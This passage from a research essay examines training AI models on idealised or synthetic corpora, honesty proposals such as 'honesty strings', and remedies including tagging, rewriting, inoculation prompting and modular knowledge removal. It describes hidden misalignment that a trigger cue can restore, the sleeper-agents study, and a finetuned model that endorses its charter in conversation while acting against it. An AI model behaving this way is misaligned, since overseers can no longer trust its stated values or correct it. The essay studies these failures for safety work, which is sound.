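Aaron Silverbook's second corpus could give a model a false belief about itself. He explains in *Special Persona Training* that he wanted to avoid the bad reputation of fictional AIs by giving the model a different kind of being to identify with. His team generated 40,000 stories of about 10,000 words each, around half a billion tokens, about angelic beings who are unfailingly helpful to humanity. The stories are set in places and periods ranging from ancient Egypt to the Great Depression, and the beings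 appear as advisers, village elders and members of ordinary households. Each story illustrates three principles from Anthropic's constitution.

Some principles were hard to dramatise without including the evil they opposed. A story against racism seemed to need a racist, and a story about preventing human extinction seemed to need a villain, whom Silverbook calls Doctor Apocalypse. The team avoided such characters only some of the time.

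Geodesic, the research group behind Tice and colleagues' work, tested the approach by training a model on text about the angels and then telling it in the system prompt that it was one of them. Silverbook describes the results as mildly positive. The stories seemed to work less well than dense, repetitive text stating that the angels are always good and that the model is one. He became more pessimistic that fiction is an efficient way to give an AI a character.

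He also doubts that developers should use this exact approach, because misleading a deployed model about whether it is a benevolent angel is likely to cause a lot of confusion. The model would keep encountering evidence against the claim, since its users would address it as an AI and its tools would be computer programs. It would then have to reject the claim or explain the evidence away. If its good behaviour depended on believing it was an angel, rejecting the claim might weaken that behaviour.

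A commenter suggested keeping the theme but making it a true metaphor. In that version, humanity has summoned a benevolent spirit with a great silicon circle, meaning that developers have drawn a good character out of a language model running in a data centre. A model that recognised the metaphor would still have an accurate description of itself.

### The case for honesty

The essay's author and both critics agree that developers should tell a model what the synthetic documents are for. The first critic doubts that this would make the documents less effective. Another commenter on the essay later proposed a more general standard, that a good explanation should still work when the model knows its developers are using that explanation to influence it. The commenter also suggested asking the current model whether it consents to a change in its training. Under such an arrangement, developers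 might wait until late in midtraining to teach the model about some of the world's horrors, as parents wait with young children, without denying that the horrors exist.

The backfire essay's preferred alternative is Claude's constitution, which in the author's view sets out ethical principles without trying to change Claude's beliefs about the world. Anthropic published a new version in January 2026 and described the constitution as a crucial part of training in its announcement, *Claude's new constitution*. Anthropic also trains on stories, as Kutasov and colleagues reported, but these are plainly fictional, so a model would learn very little by discovering that they were made up.

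In *Claude's Constitution*, Anthropic commits to explaining its reasoning rather than just dictating, telling Claude what it needs to know about its situation, and seeking its feedback on major decisions that might affect it. The company also says it cares about being honest with Claude more generally.

That last commitment has limits. Anthropic says it is still considering how to balance honesty against other needs in training and deployment, such as testing Claude in artificial scenarios that would be dangerous or infeasible to set up for real. It acknowledges that it has far more information and power than Claude, and hopes at least to find ways for Claude to trust it "when it counts". The passage mentions training as well as testing, so it appears not to rule out some invented documents.

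Anthropic gives both moral and practical reasons for treating Claude well. It doesn't know whether Claude is a moral patient, a being whose interests matter for their own sake, but considers the possibility serious enough to call for caution. If Claude is a moral patient, deceiving it could wrong it. Anthropic also argues that values hold up better under pressure when whoever holds them has understood, examined and endorsed them than when they are imposed from outside. A model that accepted a value because of false news reports hasn't had a fair chance to examine it.

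In *Being honest with AIs*, an essay published by the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, Lukas Finnveden argues for honesty mainly because it would help developers bargain with AIs. Developers might accidentally create an AI whose goals conflict with theirs, and then want to offer it something in return for revealing those goals or helping with safety research. The offer is useless unless the AI believes it. AIs have good reason to doubt it, because humans control what AIs see and remember, and routinely test them in made-up situations. When Gemini rejected true news as a hoax, it showed how such doubt can extend to honest information.

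Finnveden makes three proposals. First, companies should not deceive AIs about deals, either by making false offers or by staging experiments that closely resemble genuine deals. Second, they should choose a fixed sequence of characters, called an "honesty string", and always tell the truth to an AI when the string is present. They would have to filter the string out of users' messages so that nobody else could misuse it. Third, they should promise to compensate AIs that are harmed by helping humans, especially if the AIs had been deceived.

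Finnveden applies the rule about deals to past experiments. Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, once offered Claude a deal to reveal whether it was misaligned, and kept the main commitments. Finnveden thinks this set a good precedent, although the prompt contained false statements about how Anthropic trains its models. He objects to an experiment in the "sleeper agents" study, which used models with hidden bad behaviour, because the researchers staged a similar situation and did not follow through even when the model confessed.

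His proposals still allow a lot of deception. He accepts training a model on false instructions for making weapons, misleading it about the safety measures around it, and testing it with staged opportunities to misbehave. He thinks a company could get most of the benefit by warning the model that some of what it has read on these subjects is false, without saying which parts, and he would no longer call that deception.

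The same warning would work less well for a utopian corpus. A model can be unsure about weapons chemistry and still rely on everything else it learned. But if the warning covered how people, companies and governments behave, the model would have little left to rely on when deciding whether to trust the warning.

Finnveden exempts pretraining from the rule about his honesty string, and so does Forethought's *A draft honesty policy for credible communication with AI systems* (2026), which turns his idea into a sample company policy. False statements may appear in pretraining next to the tags that mark honest communication, so that the model can read real discussions of the tags. A company could therefore pretrain a model on a utopian corpus without breaking the rule about the tags, though neither exemption was written with such a corpus in mind.

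But it would damage the evidence that makes the policy believable. Forethought wants the pretraining corpus to include records of how the company has used the tags, such as logs and internal messages, and forbids tampering with data to exaggerate how well the company keeps its word. Finnveden hopes that future AIs will find public discussion of a company's promises in their training text and recognise that it is too organic to be fake.

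Both proposals therefore depend on models being able to tell real documents from fabricated ones, which is also the first premise of the backfire argument. The ability that would let a model confirm that a promise was genuine could also let it recognise the invented news reports in its corpus. Without that ability, the model might never notice the invented reports, but it could not verify the promise. In either case, a company that had filled the corpus with false reports of trustworthy companies would have given the model a reason to doubt the true ones.

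## What can developers do about the gap?

A company that wants an AI to believe its promises has a good reason not to fill the training corpus with invented news. But it can still write about the conduct it hopes for. It can also keep harmful text in the corpus with a warning, store dangerous knowledge in a removable part of the model, or introduce the model to dishonest people later. Researchers have tested parts of each of these remedies, but never on a model trained on an entirely idealised corpus.

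### Present ideals as ideals

Developers could write training documents stating that banks should refund defrauded customers but many don't, and explaining how an AI should treat a customer who has lost money, rather than falsely reporting that every bank gives refunds. The model would then not learn a false claim or later encounter evidence that it had been deceived.

The training procedure in *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026) shows how a developer can teach a model a set of ideals without needing to make false statements about the world. A language model writes documents describing the rules of a constitution in various settings. Another model answers questions when given the constitution, and the researchers keep only the answers that follow the rules. They train on these answers with the constitution removed, then use reinforcement learning, in which a judge model scores new answers against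 the constitution.

Documents are cheap to produce. Slocum and colleagues paid about $80 for the 20 million tokens they used to plant each false fact, and honest documents should cost about the same. A bigger drawback than price may be that a model seems to learn less from a description of good conduct than from examples of it.

Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, studied this in an invented world where AI clerks assign crews to trading voyages. A charter specifies which crew should get each voyage, regardless of price. The researchers trained models on documents about all seven clauses of the charter, then finetuned them on examples that demonstrated only five. On the other two clauses, the documents raised the share of correct choices from 19% to 53% in the 110-billion-parameter GLM-4.5-Air and from 26% to 37% in a smaller Gemma model. The gains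 shrank when the researchers replaced documents showing AIs applying these two clauses with the same amount of general description. Openly fictional stories could supply such examples without making false claims.

Labelling invented reports as invented probably wouldn't help much if a developer still wants to use them. Slocum and colleagues found that a disclaimer does little to stop a model from learning a plausible falsehood. They also tried announcing that a document came from "Makebelievistan" and listing exactly which parts were false, but neither worked any better.

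Telling models about SDF did not reduce their belief in the planted false facts either. The researchers tried training models on 40,000 paraphrases of a blog post explaining the method before planting the facts, and separately tried putting the post in the prompt of models that had already learned them. So developers can probably disclose what synthetic documents are for without making them less effective, but disclosure won't protect the model from false beliefs.

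Even the instruction to pretend, which did prevent belief in training conversations, was less reliable at the top of an ordinary document.

All these labels concerned false facts, whereas the label "this is how we hope you will act" introduces something the model is supposed to adopt. Kutasov and colleagues had success with documents about Claude's constitution, which suggests that a model can learn from openly stated ideals, but they didn't compare the same documents with and without such a label.

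### Keep harmful text and tag it

Tagging lets a model learn from bad text without imitating it. Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*, tested an early version called conditional training. They divided each document into segments, usually sentences, and had a classifier give each segment x a score R(x). They then put a tag c before it:

c = good if R(x) ≥ t, and bad otherwise,

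where t is a threshold the researchers chose. The model learned to predict the tags and the text together. When the researchers wanted it to write, they began with the good tag, so it continued with the kind of text that had followed that tag in training.

The models had 124 million parameters and were trained on 3.32 billion tokens. Conditional training reduced the average toxicity of their output from 0.0141 to 0.0011, on a scale from 0 to 1. It also reduced leaks of personal information and violations of a code style guide. Filtering prevented bad output nearly as well, and did better on code style, but it damaged general ability more on two of the three tasks.

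Tagging worked best when it began early. When the researchers tagged only the second half of the corpus, the personal-information score was 0.0018, compared with 0.0013 for tagging throughout (lower is better). Tagging adds a modest amount of computation, since a small classifier can score the corpus. But a language model acting as an attacker kept finding prompts that produced worse output, and the scores were still rising after ten rounds.

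Tagging training text as good or bad lets the model still read about cruelty and fraud, which helps a developer worried about an idealised corpus. But a model that always writes under the good tag may also predict that other people will behave well. If asked how a suspicious supplier is likely to reply, it might write an honest supplier's reply. The developer would want the model to behave according to the good tag but predict other people using both, and Korbak and colleagues did not test whether it can.

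### Rewrite harmful text to explain the harm

*Safety Pretraining* combined tags with rewriting. Classifiers scored web pages from 0 (safest) to 5 (most harmful). A language model rewrote pages with scores of 1 to 3, adding context about why the material was sensitive or dangerous. It turned pages with scores of 4 and 5 into conversations in which an assistant refuses a harmful request, and then into educational articles about the ethics of the request. The rewritten pages alone came to more than 100 billion tokens.

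The researchers also scattered a warning tag through harmful passages. When the trained model writes, a search procedure considers several continuations at each step and discards the half most likely to lead to the warning tag. It then chooses the most probable of the rest.

After ordinary safety training, models with and without these changes almost never complied with harmful requests. The differences appeared when the researchers finetuned them on harmless mathematics problems:

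| Pretraining data | Harmful requests the model complied with |
|---|---|
| Unfiltered text | 38.8% |
| Only the safest text | 43.8% |
| Safest text plus rewritten pages | 33.6% |
| The same plus refusals | 25.1% |
| The same plus moral education | 20.0% |
| The same plus warning tags | about 8% |

Introducing the tags only after pretraining left the rate at about 30%. This supports Korbak and colleagues' finding that tags work better when a model learns them early.

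Rewriting may also preserve knowledge that filtering removes. *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (Sam, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) used the same kinds of data and the same model size, 1.7 billion parameters. A model that received the rewritten material from the start answered 12.7% of trivia questions correctly, compared with 6.0% for one trained only on safe text. Probes could distinguish safe from harmful text more easily in models that had received the rewritten material earlier, which suggests that these models represented harm more distinctly.

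But rewriting can idealise the text again. One original page in *Safety Pretraining* describes a postcard of the 1920 lynchings in Duluth, Minnesota, and mentions that such postcards were popular souvenirs. In the rewritten version, a parent tells a child that some people once did "very hurtful things". Its opening leaves out the town, the year and the souvenir trade. A model needs details like these to understand how ordinary people took part in an atrocity. Developers who rewrite text on this scale would have to check what the rewriting removes as well as whether the result is safe.

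### Ask for the bad behaviour during training

Inoculation prompting is meant for training data that teaches a useful trait and an unwanted one together. The developer adds an instruction asking for the unwanted trait, trains on the data, and removes the instruction before deployment. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) finetuned GPT-4.1 on mathematics problems with answers written in Spanish and in capital letters. When every example began with the instruction "You always speak in Spanish", the finished model answered in English but still often used capitals.

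The method also worked on emergent misalignment. Adding "You are a malicious, evil assistant" to three sets of training data, including insecure code, almost completely prevented the broader bad behaviour that each would otherwise have caused. The models still learned the narrow behaviour in the data, such as writing insecure code.

Tan and colleagues think this works because training changes a model less when the text is less surprising. If the instruction already makes the model likely to answer in Spanish, training does little to make it speak Spanish everywhere. The meaning of the instruction therefore matters. A similar instruction that didn't mention errors in the code failed to prevent misalignment.

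The researchers tested this explanation by first training a smaller model to associate an assistant called Alice with writing in capitals and one called Bob with writing in Spanish. Prompts that relied on these associations worked as inoculations only after the model had learned them. Telling a model to act as a fraudster during training might therefore not work if its earlier training data included nothing about fraud, because it wouldn't have learned to associate fraudsters with any particular behaviour.

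Other traits can be separated in the same way. *Inoculation Prompting* (2025), a different paper with the same main title, describes training that favoured playful and brief answers. A model that was asked for brevity during this training became almost as playful as one trained without that request, but it learned almost none of the unwanted brevity.

A developer might use the method on the idealised documents, training the model with an instruction that says nobody lies in this story and removing the instruction before deployment. Ideally, the model would keep the characters' kindness but not their belief that everyone is honest. Slocum and colleagues show that an instruction to pretend can prevent a false belief, and Tan and colleagues show that a prompt can separate two traits, speaking Spanish and writing in capital letters. No one appears to have tried this with kindness and trust, which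 are much harder to tell apart, and the instruction might prevent the model from learning either.

Inoculation may also hide a trait without removing it. Tan and colleagues found that the instruction "You write insecure code" could bring back the broader misalignment, although they had never used it in training. Dubiński and colleagues warn more generally that common remedies can leave misalignment hidden until a particular cue appears.

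Later work has tried to make the cue harder to find by using an invented word. In *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026), the models' misalignment rose sharply when the researchers put this word back into the system prompt, to about the level of an untreated comparison model. In *Neologism Inoculation Prompting* (2026), the researchers train a new token to represent the unwanted trait while keeping the rest of the model fixed, then use it as the whole system prompt during finetuning. They propose deleting the token from the deployed model so that users can't enter it, but ordinary words with a similar meaning might still bring out the trait.

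### Store dangerous knowledge separately

Anthropic points out that refusals and output filters leave dangerous knowledge inside a model, so a determined attacker may still reach it. Filtering the training data removes the knowledge for everyone, including people with a good reason to use it. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that lets developers remove a subject for some users and keep it for others. AE Studio, a software company, developed the method with Anthropic.

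The method is called GRAM, for gradient-routed auxiliary modules. Each layer of a language model contains a block of adjustable parameters that processes every token. GRAM adds several much smaller blocks, called modules, one for each sensitive subject. If h is the input to the layer's blocks, their combined output is

E₁(h) + m₂E₂(h) + m₃E₃(h) + …

E₁ is the main block, which is always active, and the other E terms are the modules. Each m is 1 when its module is on and 0 when it is off.

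When the model reads a virology paper in training, the virology module is on and always learns from it. The rest of the model learns from it only some of the time, typically half, which encourages specialised knowledge to collect in the module. When the model reads general text, training occasionally turns on a random module so that the model learns to work with or without it. To remove virology from a deployed model, the developer turns off the virology module.

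Roland and colleagues measured the results with a compute ratio. A ratio of 0.6 means the model predicts a kind of text as well as an ordinary model did after 60% of its training. They began with children's stories on 48 topics and put four of the topics in modules. On the topics they kept, GRAM scored 0.95 and models trained on filtered text scored 0.96. On one removed topic, the scores were 0.61 and 0.65. These scores are well above zero because a model can predict much of a story from its general knowledge of language, even without knowing the topic.

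The next experiment used models with 800 million parameters, trained on 16 billion tokens of general text and about 40 million tokens on each of four subjects, which were virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and a rare programming language. GRAM removed and retained these subjects about as well as filtering did, with a fifth as much training, because one model replaced five. The removal also withstood finetuning on about half a million tokens of the removed subject. The same finetuning mostly undid another method, which tried to erase knowledge from a finished model.

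The results held for models of up to 5 billion parameters. Larger models fell further behind ordinary models of the same size on the removed subject, although Roland and colleagues note that they still improved at it in absolute terms. Developers can also use any combination of the modules, so four modules give sixteen versions of a model.

GRAM's most useful result for everyday harms may be its performance when half of the training text had no subject labels. The compute ratio on removed subjects was 0.60, compared with 0.85 for filtering, which treated all unlabelled text as harmless. Once a module has learned virology from labelled text, it also seems to absorb much of the unlabelled virology. But these labels were missing at random, and the researchers don't know what happens when the errors follow a pattern, as they do when abuse filters miss politely worded threats.

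Everyday harms are also harder to separate from useful knowledge than virology is. Roland and colleagues say clean separation may be impossible when two abilities overlap substantially. A module for fraud would probably contain much of what a model needs to know about trust, money and persuasion.

Developers would also have to decide when to turn such a module on. Few users need advanced virology, but almost anyone can receive a forged invoice. An assistant that handles email would need its fraud module on all the time, which defeats the purpose of making it removable. Supplying a guide in the prompt, as O'Brien and colleagues' work on missing biology suggests, would still require someone to realise that the guide is needed.

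Anthropic had not applied GRAM to its production models when it announced the work in July 2026. The modules increase the active parameters in the blocks they extend by up to 10%, and the method would complicate an already difficult training process. The researchers also had not tested whether the separation survives post-training, when a model learns to act as an assistant.

### Introduce the real world later

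A developer could train a model first on an idealised corpus and later on realistic encounters with confused users, frauds and institutions that fail. The closest evidence comes from Sam and colleagues, who varied when models first received rewritten harmful material and refusals during 600 billion tokens of pretraining. Some models received them from the start, while others trained only on safe text for the first 20% or 60% of pretraining, or for all of it.

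With ordinary text generation, the base models that received the material after 20% or 60% of pretraining were the safest, and the one that never received it was the least safe. With the search procedure that avoids the warning tag, introducing the material from the start worked best. These results support a protected early stage followed by careful exposure during pretraining, but they don't show that developers can postpone the exposure until post-training or deployment.

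Later training could correct a base rate if the model learned to treat realistic requests as a separate kind of text. Suppose it sees 1 million idealised requests, 100 of them deceptive, and then 10,000 realistic ones, 200 of them deceptive. If it pooled them, its estimate would be 300 in 1,010,000, or 0.03%, and it would need almost a million realistic requests to reach 1%. If it kept the two kinds apart, it would estimate 2% for realistic requests after the first 10,000. A neural network doesn't count like this, but the example shows why a small amount of realistic training might work, and why the correction could fail when a request resembles the idealised text.

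A correct base rate would not give the model all the concepts it lacked. In Baines and colleagues' experiment, finetuning demonstrated five clauses of a charter but not the other two. The model learned the five equally well whether or not it had already read documents about the charter, but it needed those documents to have much success with the two it hadn't been shown. By analogy, a model trained on forged invoices could learn to catch them but still miss a romance scam, because it had never read about how people exploit affection. In a related experiment with an invented programming language, models got worse at the rules the examples didn't cover as finetuning continued.

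Realistic training could also undo the character that the idealised corpus was meant to create. Baines and colleagues trained GLM-4.5-Air on 190 million tokens about the charter, then finetuned it on 8,192 examples in which the charter's choice was also the cheapest crew. When the charter's choice and the cheapest crew later differed, the model followed the charter 90% of the time. When they repeated the finetuning with 164 of the examples (2%) changed to favour the cheapest crew over the charter's choice, that figure fell to 13%.

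In conversation, the altered model endorsed the charter about as often as before, so a developer who only asked about its values would have missed the change. Reinforcement learning weakened the character even without conflicting examples. Models that reasoned in writing sometimes quoted the charter and then chose the cheaper crew anyway.

Kindness and profit often conflict in real work. A few rewarded examples of an assistant overcharging a customer might outweigh many stories about fair dealing. But most of the evidence for this comes from one invented task, usually with a single training run for each condition, and the researchers expect companies to have better methods. Kutasov and colleagues found that good character persisted when reinforcement learning rewarded harmless behaviour. A developer who uses realistic encounters in training should therefore include good responses to them,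 and check the model's behaviour as well as its stated values.

A limited release could expose the model to situations that developers hadn't thought to invent. The company would offer the model to a small group, cap the money it can spend, have people review its decisions, and use its mistakes in later training. But the choice of users could distort the results. If 1 in 50 requests from the public is deceptive, 1,000 of them should contain about 20 deceptive ones. A thousand requests from carefully vetted customers might contain none, which would seem to confirm the training data's picture of a world where nobody lies. No published experiment appears to have tested limited release as a remedy for the effects of training on an idealised corpus.

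### Which remedies address which dangers?

In the table, "tested" means researchers have run a relevant experiment, even if the remedy failed or the experiment covered only part of the danger. "Argued" means there is a reason to expect an effect, good or bad, but no direct test. "Unknown" means there is neither.

| Remedy | False beliefs | Missing knowledge of harms | Misplaced trust | Values that don't carry over | Discovery of being misled |
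|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Present ideals as ideals and disclose the purpose | Tested: labels rarely stop plausible falsehoods | Unknown | Unknown | Tested: openly stated ideals can help | Argued |
| Tag harmful text | Unknown | Argued | Argued: may idealise predictions of other people | Tested: less toxic output | Argued: the real text remains |
| Rewrite harmful text with context | Argued: may remove important facts | Tested: clearer separation of safe and harmful text | Unknown | Tested: refusals last longer | Unknown |
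| Inoculation prompting | Tested: an instruction to pretend works in conversations | Argued: needs the concept first | Unknown | Tested: works, but some prompts restore the trait | Unknown |
| Store knowledge separately or supply it when needed | Unknown | Tested: works for technical subjects | Argued: fraud knowledge must stay on | Unknown | Unknown |
| Realistic encounters in later training | Argued: can correct base rates | Tested: poor results on rules without examples | Argued | Tested: a few conflicting examples can undo the character | Unknown |
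| Limited release | Argued | Argued | Argued: depends on who is invited | Argued | Unknown |
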